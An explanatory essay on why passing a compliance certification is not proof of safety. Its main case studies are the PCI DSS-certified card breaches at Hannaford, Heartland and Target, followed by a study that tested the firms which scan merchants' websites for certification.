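# Compliance and Process Certification Mistaken for Safety or Security

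## What does a certificate establish?

In September 2013 the security firm Trustwave certified that Target, an American retail chain, met the payment-card industry's security standard, and from 27 November thieves took the card data of about 40 million customers from its stores, according to the company's finance chief, Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*. The case calls into question the inference that something is safe because an outside body checked it against a set of rules and found that it met them. People make this inference about shops, factories, cars, aircraft, medical implants and software, usually without stating it. The conclusion is sometimes true, but whether the certificate is a good reason to believe it depends on conditions that the person reading the certificate can rarely check.

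Most people who rely on certificates have no real alternative. A diner does not walk through the kitchen before ordering, and a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers cannot send its own engineers to all of them, so one competent inspection has to serve many buyers. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint communiqué from the International Accreditation Forum and the International Organization for Standardization, describes how buyers use certificates for ISO 9001, a quality management standard, to choose suppliers and to decide who may tender for a contract. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) observe in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that buyers also increasingly look to voluntary standards for worker safety.

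Mistaking a certificate for proof of safety can itself cause harm. In a survey reported by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, 47% of drivers wrongly believed that passing the MOT, the compulsory vehicle test, meant their car would be safe for the next 12 months. About 42% of owners said they had skipped servicing because their car had a valid certificate. If those answers are accurate, the certificate led some owners to neglect maintenance that keeps a car safe.

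### The terms

Compliance means meeting the written requirements of a standard, law or contract. A restaurant complies with a hygiene code if its fridges stay below the temperature in the code and its cooks wash their hands when the code requires it. Compliance and safety overlap, but either can occur without the other. Matters of Testing, the blog of the British vehicle-testing agency, explains that drivers have two separate legal duties, to keep the car roadworthy and to hold an MOT certificate. A roadworthy car may never have been tested, and a car with a certificate may have developed a fault since its test. In software, *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a pilot that readied a security-monitoring product for the European Union's new product-security law. Most of the gaps the team found were in documents. The protection was in place, but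 nobody had approved the policy or indexed the evidence. This was only one pilot, but it illustrates that a poor audit result need not mean a poorly protected system.

Certification is a statement by an assessor that an organisation, process or product met a standard when the assessor examined it. For example, a hygiene certificate in a restaurant window means that an inspector compared the kitchen with the code on a particular day and found that it complied. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines a "specified requirement" as a "need or expectation that is stated". An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user. These definitions don't mention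 safety, and they don't cover a need that nobody wrote down, however important. ISO/IEC also note that the statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as the grounds for such confidence and requires credible evidence to support it. A framed certificate may make a diner confident that a restaurant's food is safe, but whether that confidence is justified depends on what the inspector examined.

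A certificate can rest on process evidence, product evidence or both, and its wording seldom makes clear how much of each. Process evidence is about how someone made or managed a thing. In a restaurant, it would include the cleaning rota, the cooks' training records and the log of fridge temperatures. Product evidence is about the thing itself, such as a swab from the chopping board, the temperature of the chicken or the number of customers who fell ill last year. Software security certification relies more on process evidence. *A Taxonomy of Functional Security Features and How They Can Be Located* (2025) notes that the proof offered is usually documentation of activities carried out, because most of the requirements describe actions to perform. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, is an exception. *Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026) points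 out that a Common Criteria evaluator also analyses the system for vulnerabilities. This analysis yields product evidence.

Box-ticking, or checkbox compliance, means satisfying the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Suppose a hygiene code requires a daily record of the fridge temperature. A cook who accurately records 12°C every morning but never has the fridge repaired has met the literal requirement, even though the fish spoils.

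Security theater is the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. CNET's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (2008) credits him with coining it. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he gives the everyday example of an office lobby guard who checks that each visitor has a photo ID, though nobody has explained how knowing this protects anyone. Box-ticking and security theater often occur together, but they are different faults, because security theater needs an audience and no written rule, while box-ticking needs a written rule and can happen in a back office that no customer sees.

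### Four steps from a pass to safety

To get from "it passed" to "it is safe", four things must all be true:

1. The organisation or maker really followed the rules.
2. The rules are enough, so that whatever follows them is safe.
3. The assessment covered the parts that matter.
4. The result still holds now, and in real use.

If any one of them fails, the certificate is no longer a reason to think the thing is safe, but the failure doesn't show that the thing is dangerous.

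A certificate can be wrong even about whether the organisation met the requirements that the assessor was there to check. Assessors have limited time, they usually see only a sample, and much of what they see is paperwork that the organisation prepared for them. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) examined equipment that controls industrial plants. Some of the products were certified under IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for such equipment, yet had weaknesses, often trivial ones, that certification to those standards should have caught.

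*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) provides the best direct evidence on whether following the rules is enough. Six researchers read three American standards line by line, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and looked for what could still go wrong if an organisation complied perfectly. They recorded 148 security concerns. The tax standard described how to restore a system from a backup after an intrusion but did not require technicians to check that the backup was clean, so they could restore the compromise along with the system. It also required users to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write the new password down near the computer, so an organisation might have chosen a better password policy with no standard at all.

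The researchers had assessed their own findings, so they asked four compliance experts to review 49 of the 148 concerns. The experts had seen 36 of them cause trouble in practice, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. This supports the study's findings, though the panel was small and a concern is not the same as a breach. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cybersecurity office, and they judged the problems about as severe as the researchers had but less likely to occur. The city had also closed several of the gaps with defences that the tax standard did not require, such as an alarm whenever an unknown device joined the network. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how other organisations also go beyond the minimum set by compliance programmes, adding their own measures to fill the gaps they see or suspect. A certified organisation may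 well be secure for reasons that have little to do with its certificate.

It matters just as much which parts the assessor examined. ISO/IEC calls this the "scope of attestation", the range of objects or characteristics that the statement covers. The version of the payment-card standard that Stevens and colleagues read applied its safeguards only to the segment of a company's network that held card data. On their reading, a company with no security controls anywhere else could pass, and an intruder could then establish a foothold in an unprotected part of the network and work inwards. They thought such an attack would seldom succeed, because several other weaknesses would have to be present at once, but would be critical if it did. Scope sometimes shrinks for practical reasons. Makers of industrial equipment often use their own unpublished communication protocols, and an auditor without the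 specification has to reconstruct it by hand. According to *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, this makes the evaluation more likely to leave those protocols out.

The widest scope gap is between an organisation's management system and its products. ISO 9001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality, and IAF and ISO stated in a communiqué that a certificate does not imply that the product meets any standard. They said it should give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply conforming products, which is a weaker but reasonable claim. (A 2019 document covering management-system certificates in general replaced the communiqué, according to IAF (2019).) IAF and ISO issued a similar statement about ISO 22000, the standard for managing food safety, and noted that such a certificate does not mean the holder will never have to recall a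 product.

Finally, a certificate describes conditions at the time of assessment, and these can change. *The MOT certificate*, a page on the Northern Ireland government's nidirect site, tells drivers that the certificate relates only to the testable items at the time of the test, and that it is not evidence of the car's condition at any other time or of its general mechanical state. Tyres wear and brakes fade between tests. Stevens and colleagues describe many organisations that do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. Conditions of use can change even faster. A kitchen that passed inspection on a quiet Tuesday morning may work quite differently on a Saturday night with two cooks off sick.

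Standards bodies recognize that certificates have limits. NIST uses a definition from an international standard on assurance, under which a claim holds for a stated duration and under stated conditions. ISO/IEC provides for "surveillance", which means repeating the assessment to keep a certificate valid, and for withdrawing the certificate when its holder no longer meets the requirements. Surveillance shortens the period in which a certificate can be out of date but cannot eliminate it, and it repeats any flaws in the original rules or scope.

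### Improving and sorting

If nobody has swabbed the chopping board and a diner knows only that the restaurant went through some procedure, that procedure can still be evidence that the food is safe. This can happen in two ways.

A certification procedure can improve the thing it certifies. A mechanic who replaces worn brake pads leaves the car safer than it was, and a hygiene course may teach a cook something. In such cases, completing the procedure is evidence of safety because procedures of that sort usually work. The strength of that evidence depends on how well they work and how bad the thing was to begin with. New pads do nothing for a leaking brake line, and "the car has been to the garage" is true whether or not the line leaks. A procedure can also make things worse. *COMMAND* (2022) criticizes "checklist security", in which paperwork probably draws resources away from security itself.

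Or it can sort good things from bad, because the bad ones fail. An examination for doctors need not teach anybody any medicine. It is informative because people who know no medicine tend not to pass it. The logic fits in a line of probability. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that a thing is safe by

P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe),

the chance that a safe thing passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. If safe things nearly always pass and unsafe ones seldom do, the ratio is large and the pass is worth a lot. If both are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A high failure rate is no proof of good sorting either, since an examiner who failed candidates by tossing a coin would fail half of them and learn nothing about any.

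Many procedures both sort and improve what they check. The MOT sorts because, as Driving for Better Business' *Driving for Work* points out, huge numbers of cars and vans fail it. It also improves vehicles, because the owner of a failed car usually has it repaired and brings it back. A procedure can also sort without improving anything. A kitchen with its records in good order may be well run, even if keeping the records does nothing to make it cleaner.

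If nothing ever fails a certification process, the process may improve candidates, but the assessor is not sorting good ones from bad. If every car passed inspection, good and bad cars would be equally certain to pass. But when certification is voluntary, bad candidates who expect to fail may never apply, so their failures do not appear in the assessor's records. In LRQA's *The Future in Focus*, a speaker for the certification company acknowledged that certification under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work, requires only a working management system, not any particular level of safety performance. The speaker then raised the possibility that it nonetheless attracts organisations that were already safer. If so, the applicants would have sorted themselves before any assessor arrived.

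Mandatory certification involves no such hidden sorting. If an inspector has visited every kitchen in town for ten years and passed them all, the visits may well have made the kitchens cleaner, but the certificates cannot help a diner choose between them.

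## What happened to card companies that had passed their assessments?

Any business that accepts payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, and the largest must have their compliance assessed on site every year. Three American companies, Hannaford, Heartland and Target, had all passed their assessments, and thieves stole millions of card numbers from each. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often certified companies lose data, but the public record is detailed enough to compare the date of each certificate with the dates of the theft.

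### How the scheme works

Five card networks (Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB) founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006, which writes and maintains the standard. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) describes the standard as a condition of taking part in the card payment system. It is not a law, and the networks enforce it through their contracts with banks.

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's till sends the card number to a processor, which works on behalf of the shop's bank. The processor forwards the number to the card network, which asks the bank that issued the card whether to approve the payment. PCI DSS applies to the shop, the processor and anyone else who stores, processes or transmits the number. The shop shows its compliance to its own bank, which is responsible to the networks for the shop's compliance. The processor shows its compliance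 to the networks. The shopper normally doesn't see these steps or the evidence of compliance.

The standard has twelve requirements. In the version that applied when Trustwave assessed Target, they were, in short:

1. Install and maintain firewalls.
2. Change the passwords and other default settings that come with purchased equipment and software.
3. Protect stored card data.
4. Encrypt card data when sending it over open, public networks.
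5. Use anti-virus software and keep it up to date.
6. Develop and maintain secure systems and applications.
7. Give access to card data only to people whose work requires it.
8. Give every user a unique login.
9. Restrict physical access to card data.
10. Record and monitor all access to card data and to the network.
11. Test security regularly.
12. Maintain a security policy for staff.

According to *Change of heart* (Kaplan, 2009), these headings cover more than 200 sub-requirements. Some produce product evidence, because somebody has to probe the network and record the results. Others, such as the staff policy, produce documents.

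How a company proves its compliance depends mostly on its size. Each network sorts merchants into levels by the number of transactions they handle in a year. In Visa's scheme, level 1 is for merchants with more than six million Visa transactions, level 2 for those with one to six million, level 3 for online sellers with between 20,000 and one million, and level 4 for everyone else. A level 1 merchant has an on-site assessment every year, usually by an approved firm called a Qualified Security Assessor, or QSA. The assessor interviews staff, reads documents, examines a sample of the systems and writes a report. Smaller merchants can generally fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead, stating whether they meet each requirement that applies to them. Companies with systems that face the internet also need an approved firm to scan those systems remotely every three months for known weaknesses.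 Large processors need the same yearly assessment and quarterly scans as the largest merchants.

Cheney cites a government count of more than 7 million American merchants that accepted cards. Nearly all were small enough to assess themselves with a questionnaire, which does not count as a certificate. Hannaford, Heartland and Target were among the few companies that outside assessors had examined, so they held the strongest proof of compliance that the scheme offers.

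### Hannaford, 2007 to 2008

Hackers broke into the network of a company related to Hannaford, a supermarket chain based in Maine, in early November 2007, according to the indictment *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2009). This led to malicious software later being placed on Hannaford's own network. Digital Transactions (2008) reported that the theft of card data began on 7 December. Hannaford passed its yearly assessment again in February 2008. It learned of the breach on 27 February, the theft stopped on 10 March, and the company announced the breach on 17 March. By then the thieves had exposed about 4.2 million card numbers, and the company knew of some 1,800 cases of fraud.

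Neither Digital Transactions nor the trade magazine Supermarket News gives the day in February when the assessor recertified Hannaford, so it isn't clear whether the company already knew about the breach. Whichever day it was, the theft had been going on for at least eight weeks.

The card industry had been urging merchants not to store card numbers, and Hannaford said that it didn't. The thieves instead put software on servers in the stores that collected card numbers as they travelled from the checkout keypad to the company's central payment system. Prosecutors said that programs of this kind periodically sent the data they collected to computers that the gang controlled, some of them in Latvia, the Netherlands and Ukraine.

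Hannaford encrypted the numbers for only part of that journey, as the standard allowed. Supermarket News explained that PCI DSS required encryption on public networks but not on private ones, though early coverage in Digital Transactions stated the rule without this limit. An assessor who saw readable card numbers crossing Hannaford's private network would therefore have found no violation of requirement 4. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digital Transactions that forensic experts were seeing thieves turn to data in transit because merchants had stopped storing card numbers. If she was right, compliance with the rule on stored data had helped shift theft to data in transit, where the rules required less protection.

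Other requirements did bear on the software itself. Under requirement 5, for example, a company must run anti-virus programs and keep them up to date. But according to the indictment, the gang tested its software against about 20 anti-virus programs and wrote it to erase files that would reveal it. A company could therefore fully meet requirement 5 and still not detect the software.

Hannaford lost its certified status as soon as the breach came to light. After that, it began to encrypt card numbers from the keypad onwards, throughout its network, and paid IBM to monitor the network around the clock. Both measures went further than the encryption and monitoring rules it had been assessed against. The company put the total cost of its improvements in the millions of dollars.

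### Heartland, 2007 to 2009

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for about 250,000 merchants, so a thief inside its payment system could collect card data from all of them at once. Its weak point was a web form, with code written about eight years earlier, that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field and the website runs them. Cheney, who reported on a workshop that Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, led in August 2009, writes that neither the yearly internal and external audits nor the company's continuous monitoring had found the flaw. Assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was there.

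Prosecutors dated the break-in to about 26 December 2007. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Heartland Payment Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2009) records that the hackers got into a payroll application, which held no card data. Carr told Kaplan that Heartland knew of the intrusion immediately and thought it had protected itself. According to a summary of the case in Proskauer's *Data Breach Class Action Fails* (2009), Heartland worked during 2008 to prevent theft from the payroll system, unaware that the attack had spread.

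On 30 April 2008, about four months after the break-in, Trustwave assessed Heartland as compliant. By Carr's account, the hackers began to capture card data two weeks later. *Heartland Data Breach May Reach Upward of 100 Million Card Accounts* (Credit Union Times, 2009) cites unnamed sources who also put the start in mid-May and said that the software stayed in place until mid-November. According to Cheney's report, though, the intruders spent almost six months trying to reach the payment network, which would mean that they reached it in June. On either date, the assessment fell between the first break-in and the theft of card data.

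Heartland discovered the software in January 2009 and announced the breach on 20 January, about eight months after the software began capturing card data. It had recorded card numbers, expiry dates and a small proportion of cardholders' names while Heartland's system was requesting approval for payments, when the data was unencrypted. In its *2008 Annual Report*, Heartland pointed out that industry guidelines did not require encryption at that stage. The same gap had exposed Hannaford's customers a few months before.

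Carr told the workshop that auditors need a wide enough remit to notice when a thief could reach the payment system by first breaking into a separate network, as had happened at Heartland. He also said that PCI compliance was a minimum and that Heartland had exceeded it, with about 7 percent of its information technology staff working on security. His account should carry limited weight because he was the chief executive of a company facing lawsuits. Heartland's president, Robert Baldwin, was blunter. He told The Green Sheet, a trade publication, that the company's certification dated from the previous April and that its measures had clearly been "inadequate to stop the attack".

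Published totals for the number of compromised cards vary, mainly between 100 million and 130 million. The lower figure dates from the first weeks after the announcement, when the card networks were telling banks and processors to expect between 80 million and slightly more than 100 million compromised accounts, according to Credit Union Times. Heartland also handled 100 million card numbers a month, according to Kaplan, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The higher figure comes from the August 2009 indictment, in which prosecutors alleged the theft of "more than approximately 130 million" card numbers. As of that December, Heartland had never issued a number of its own, according to *Judge dismisses shareholder lawsuit against Heartland* (2009).

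The prosecutors' figure is probably better, because they had several more months of evidence than the card networks did. It is still an allegation, because Albert Gonzalez, the hacker named in the indictment, pleaded guilty and no trial tested the number. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of his plea, *Major International Hacker Pleads Guilty for Massive Attack on U.S. Retail*, refers only to tens of millions of cards. A third total, 160 million, comes from the department's *Russian National Admits Role in Largest Known Data Breach Conspiracy Ever Prosecuted* (2015) and covers every company that the wider conspiracy attacked, not just Heartland.

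### Target, 2013

Trustwave, which had assessed Heartland, also certified Target, on 20 September 2013. The coincidence proves little, because Trustwave was one of the leading firms in the business. The certificate's scope matters more, because the thieves began their attack outside the part of the network it covered. Target stated in its annual filing to investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant.

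The most detailed public reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own forensic investigation, so many of its details rest on unnamed sources. They used the defence company Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker has to complete, from gathering information about the victim to carrying off the data. Because the attacker must succeed at every step, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The staff found several steps at which Target might have done so.

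The thieves got in through Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network for billing and project management. According to press reports, they infected Fazio's computers by email and stole its login details at least two months before the breach. If that timing is right, they had a way in by about the time Trustwave signed the certificate, or soon after. Investigators said Fazio relied on a free consumer anti-malware program that did not check for threats in real time. Target could have required contractors to confirm their identity with a second step, such as a code sent to a phone, but a former manager said it rarely did so for low-level ones. PCI DSS required such a step for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one, so the rule did not cover the stolen login.

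The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. They began testing their software on a few tills on 15 November, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills. Getting from a contractor's billing account to the tills should have been difficult. The staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems, and a former member of the company's security team thought the contractors' portal was probably not fully cut off from the rest of the network. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers reached the tills. One theory is that they used a default account in management software. Under Requirement 2, companies must remove or change such accounts, so if the theory is correct, Target was breaking a rule in the standard it had just passed.

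Target also had tools that could detect the attack. Mulligan listed firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools against data loss among its defences. Around 28 November the company's anti-virus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November its FireEye intrusion-detection system raised an urgent alert as the attackers installed the software that would carry the card data out, and it raised more when they updated that software on the night of 2 December. Target's security team did not act on the alerts, and it had not allowed the system to delete the software automatically. The Senate staff suggested that, if the system often gave false alarms, people may have taken this alert for another one because it had a generic name.

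The software on the tills copied each card's details from the machine's memory just before encryption. On 2 December the attackers began moving the collected data through a compromised Target server to computers outside the company, at least one of them in Russia. They took 11 gigabytes in about two weeks, sending it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among ordinary daytime traffic. The first FireEye alert came two days before any of this data left, and a response in that time could have kept the card numbers inside Target's network.

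Target learned of the breach when the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December. Sources differ on when the theft ended. Mulligan said customers' cards were exposed from 27 November to 18 December, while the Senate staff's timeline has the attackers losing their foothold on 15 December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* reports that Target removed most of the malicious software on 15 December and the rest on 18 December, which probably explains the difference.

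The thieves took data from about 40 million payment cards and personal details, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, of up to 70 million people. The Senate staff's analysis gives a total of 110 million customers, but this counts some people twice. Target estimated that at least 12 million people were in both groups, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the total was at most 98 million. By November 2014 the breach had cost Target $248 million, before insurance payments.

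At a hearing on the day the staff published their analysis, the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, John Rockefeller, said that Target would testify that it had followed its industry's standards, and that this "wasn't enough" (*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). He treated the certificate as accurate, but if the theory about the default account is right, Target had not fully followed the standard.

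### Where the cases agree and differ

The order of events was different at each company.

| | Hannaford | Heartland | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed assessment | February 2008 | 30 April 2008 | 20 September 2013 |
| First break-in | About three months earlier, at a related company | About four months earlier | 53 days later |
| Card theft began | 8 to 12 weeks earlier | About two weeks later | 68 days later |
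| Time from start of theft to discovery | 82 days | About eight months | 15 days |
| Cards | 4.2 million | 130 million, as alleged | About 40 million |

The attackers got in through a related company's network in one case, a payroll application in another and a contractor's billing account in the third, rather than through the company's own card systems. From there they moved to the card data, a route that Stevens and colleagues expected to succeed only rarely. Three breaches don't refute that estimate, since nobody counts the intruders who gave up, but they show that the route worked against large companies that had passed an outside assessment.

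The thieves also copied card numbers while the numbers were readable, in transit or in a till's memory, so they did not have to break any encryption. None of the companies found the theft quickly through the controls its assessor had checked. Hannaford learned of its breach through fraud on customers' cards, and Target through a call from the government.

The dates affect how much each certificate can be blamed. Target's may have been accurate when Trustwave signed it, since nobody had yet broken into the network and the company could have changed something in the following weeks. That explanation is harder to accept for Hannaford, because thieves were already taking card numbers when it passed. Hannaford's certificate could still have been accurate, because an assessor compares a company's controls with the requirements and does not search for intruders, so a company might meet every requirement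 with a thief on its servers. Heartland was assessed after hackers had broken into the company but before they reached the cards.

The thefts would also have required different measures to stop them. At Hannaford and Heartland, a rule extending encryption to private networks would have made the stolen numbers useless unless the thieves also got the keys. That rule would not have helped Target, where thieves took the data from the tills before it was encrypted. Target had already bought the system that detected its attackers, but it needed someone to respond to the alarm.

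## Did the companies, the assessors or the standard fail?

Each of the three breaches has three possible explanations. The company may have stopped following the rules after its assessment, the assessor may have passed a company that was already breaking them, or the rules may have been too weak to keep thieves out. More than one can be true of the same breach, but they call for different remedies, because a stricter assessor can't make up for inadequate rules, and better rules don't help if companies stop following them after the assessment.

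### The companies

Visa blamed the companies. Ellen Richey, its chief enterprise risk officer, told a Visa security conference in March 2009 that Heartland had validated its compliance but had not maintained it, which left it open to attack. The blog post *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (Dissent, 2009) quotes the speech at length. Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant service providers, and Richey said the company would face fines and probation. The breach did not make her question Visa's existing tools. A contributor to Finextra, a financial technology news site, quoted her broader claim that no breached company had yet been found to be meeting the standard at the time of its breach.

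There is a good case for Richey's view. Visa requires merchants and processors to comply at all times, and an assessor who visits once a year cannot answer for what a company does the rest of the year. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off repairs and then assign one or two full-time employees for 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish them just in time. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, takes a similar position to Visa's. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, its chief technology officer said that the standards help to prevent breaches when companies implement and maintain them properly.

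Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also sells PCI DSS assessments, has measured how often companies lapse. Its figures come from interim assessments, which assessors carry out some months before the yearly one. According to Digital Transactions, Verizon's 2015 report found that 80% of organisations failed the interim assessment. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reported that the share keeping every control in place reached 55.4% in 2016, then fell for three years, to 27.9% in 2019.

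Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) covers 2023, when at most 47.6% of organisations were fully compliant. Full compliance means meeting all twelve requirements, so the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the one kept up least often. That was Requirement 11, regular security testing, which 47.6% had fully kept up. The sample was small. It was probably about 63 organisations, since every percentage Verizon gives for full compliance with a requirement in 2023 matches a whole number out of 63. Assessors found few controls missing, between 2.3% and 9.1% under each requirement.

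These lapses support Richey's account of how companies behave, but they weaken her claim about breaches. If most companies are out of compliance at any given time, most breached companies will be too, even if compliance does nothing to stop thieves. Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010) reported that 22% of organisations were compliant when Verizon first examined them. At that rate, investigators would find about 78 of every 100 breached companies non-compliant even if the standard gave no protection.

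Forensic investigators would probably find more than 78, because they know that something went wrong and can follow the intruder's path, comparing each system along it with the standard. A yearly assessor looks at a sample of systems and may have no reason to suspect any of them. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 separate controls in version 3.2, so a thorough search is likely to find one missing, whether or not its absence helped the thieves.

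Richey's claim is therefore very hard for any breach to refute, since the breach is what sets off the search, but it isn't true by definition. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* explains that Visa can charge a bank when the bank's merchant or processor fails to comply. Visa may waive the charge if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or at the time of the breach, so it evidently thinks an investigation could end that way. The number of charges waived on these grounds would test Richey's claim much better than its wording does, but the document doesn't give that number.

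A fair comparison would put breached and unbreached companies through the same examination. Verizon made a rough comparison of this kind in 2010, and its investigators found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. This is evidence for Visa's explanation, although Verizon sold assessments, and a company that is careless about the standard may be careless about much else. The finding also fits poorly with Richey's claim, because "50% less likely", taken literally, means that some breached organisations were compliant.

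Heartland is a poor example of a company that lapsed after its assessment, because the flaw in its web form that let the hackers in was there each time assessors certified it, and the hackers were already inside when it passed in April 2008. Heartland may have neglected other controls that would have stopped the hackers later, but in the passage that Dissent quotes, Richey did not name any requirement that the company had broken.

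Her defence of the standard also makes certificates less useful to the people who rely on them. The Finextra contributor called it a "clever get-out", because Visa could take credit for enforcing the standard and still treat a certificate as worthless after a breach. Visa still describes its Global Registry of Service Providers as the industry's source for compliant providers and urges clients to work only with approved ones. If a company can fall out of compliance within weeks, the registry shows clients only that it passed its last assessment.

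### The assessors

Bob Carr, Heartland's chief executive, blamed the assessors. In an August 2009 interview with CSO, a magazine for security managers, he said that their audits had been "of no value whatsoever". He said they had told Heartland that it was compliant and had not known that thieves were commonly attacking other companies in the same way. Heartland later learned that the same malicious software had hit 300 other companies. If Carr's account is accurate, his complaint was reasonable, because a company can't easily see attacks on its competitors and an assessor with many clients is more likely to hear of them.

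Rich Mogull (2009), of the security research firm Securosis, replied the same day in *An Open Letter to Robert Carr, CEO of Heartland Payment Systems*. He argued that an assessor's job is to confirm that a company meets the standard, not to judge its defences as a whole. He compared assessors to financial auditors, who make spot checks and whom nobody blames when robbers hijack an armoured car. He said that even an accurate audit can be out of date the next day, for example if somebody leaves a bank's vault unlocked. Mogull thought that a chief executive should know this, and wrote that trusting the audit to show that Heartland was safe from attack would be "borderline negligence".

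Carr and Mogull agreed more than the tone of the letter suggests. Carr had said in the same interview that being compliant doesn't mean being secure, and Mogull called the system of standards and audits flawed and unreliable for preventing breaches. They disagreed mainly about what an assessor owes a client. Mogull had the better argument about warnings of new attacks, because an assessor reports on whether a company meets the requirements, and the company's own security staff are responsible for keeping up with attackers.

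His defence is less convincing on the flaw in the web form. PCI DSS required a penetration test every year, in which a specialist tries to break into the company's systems. A reader, Mike Katz, agreed with Mogull about the assessor but thought SQL injection was common enough that the tester should have caught it. Either the tester missed the flaw, or nobody tested the form because it belonged to a system that held no card data. Mogull couldn't say which, and complained that Carr had yet to tell anyone how the breach happened.

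### A test of the scanning firms

Researchers can't easily observe an on-site assessment, but anyone with a website can order a remote scan. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) ordered scans to test the firms that scan merchants' websites every three months. These scans are the main outside check on most online merchants, which have no on-site audit.

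The researchers built an online shop from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and planted 35 flaws in it. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers in readable form, and no remote scan could detect them. A remote scan could detect the other 29, and under the scanning rules a merchant had to fix 26 of those to receive a certificate. To protect real shoppers, the researchers used a dummy payment system, never advertised the site and took it offline after each scan.

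They then ordered scans from six firms, four approved by the Council and two not. Two of the approved firms offered free trials, so the researchers paid only the other four. Each firm first scanned the shop with all its flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what the firm told them to fix and ordered another scan, to find the smallest set of repairs that would earn a certificate.

| Firm | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
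|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six firms certified a shop that still had major flaws, and their prices were a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 ran its scans on Scanner 1's system, so its customers got the same results for about a sixth of Scanner 1's price. The cheapest approved firm left fewer flaws in place than Scanner 1 or Scanner 4.

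None of the scanners detected that the shop sent login details without encryption, or found either of the two places where it was open to SQL injection, the kind of attack that let hackers into Heartland. They had probably tested for these flaws, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledged that such flaws are hard to find from outside. They also tried four general-purpose scanners for website weaknesses. One found one of the two SQL injection flaws, and the other three found neither.

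That excuse doesn't apply to flaws the firms found and then ignored. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the Council's scanning guide, but only two made the researchers close it. Overall, five of the six broke the guide by certifying the shop despite flaws like this. The best scanner also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get its certificate.

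The approved firms had also been certified through a similar test. To join the Council's list, a scanning firm pays a fee and has to find flaws in a test system. A member of the Council told the researchers that the Council keeps changing this test so that firms can't learn to pass it, and that it warns or removes firms after customers complain. In this small sample, approval did not guarantee that a firm would find serious flaws in a shop it had never seen.

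To find out whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers wrote a scanner that checked for 17 of the flaws without disturbing a live website. They ran it on 1,203 online shops in 2019, and 1,031, or 86%, had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The most common, in 63% of shops, was the lack of a check on scripts loaded from other websites. Without this check, a shop may keep running a script after a criminal has altered it to steal card numbers. It wasn't the only problem, since 43% of the shops had two or more disqualifying flaws. The scanner seems to have been accurate, with one false alarm in a sample of 100 shops.

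It is less clear who was at fault in those shops. The researchers did not know which of them held certificates. They assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one, but some banks may never have checked. If so, the scanning firms were not involved, and the banks had let merchants operate without the evidence that the card networks demand.

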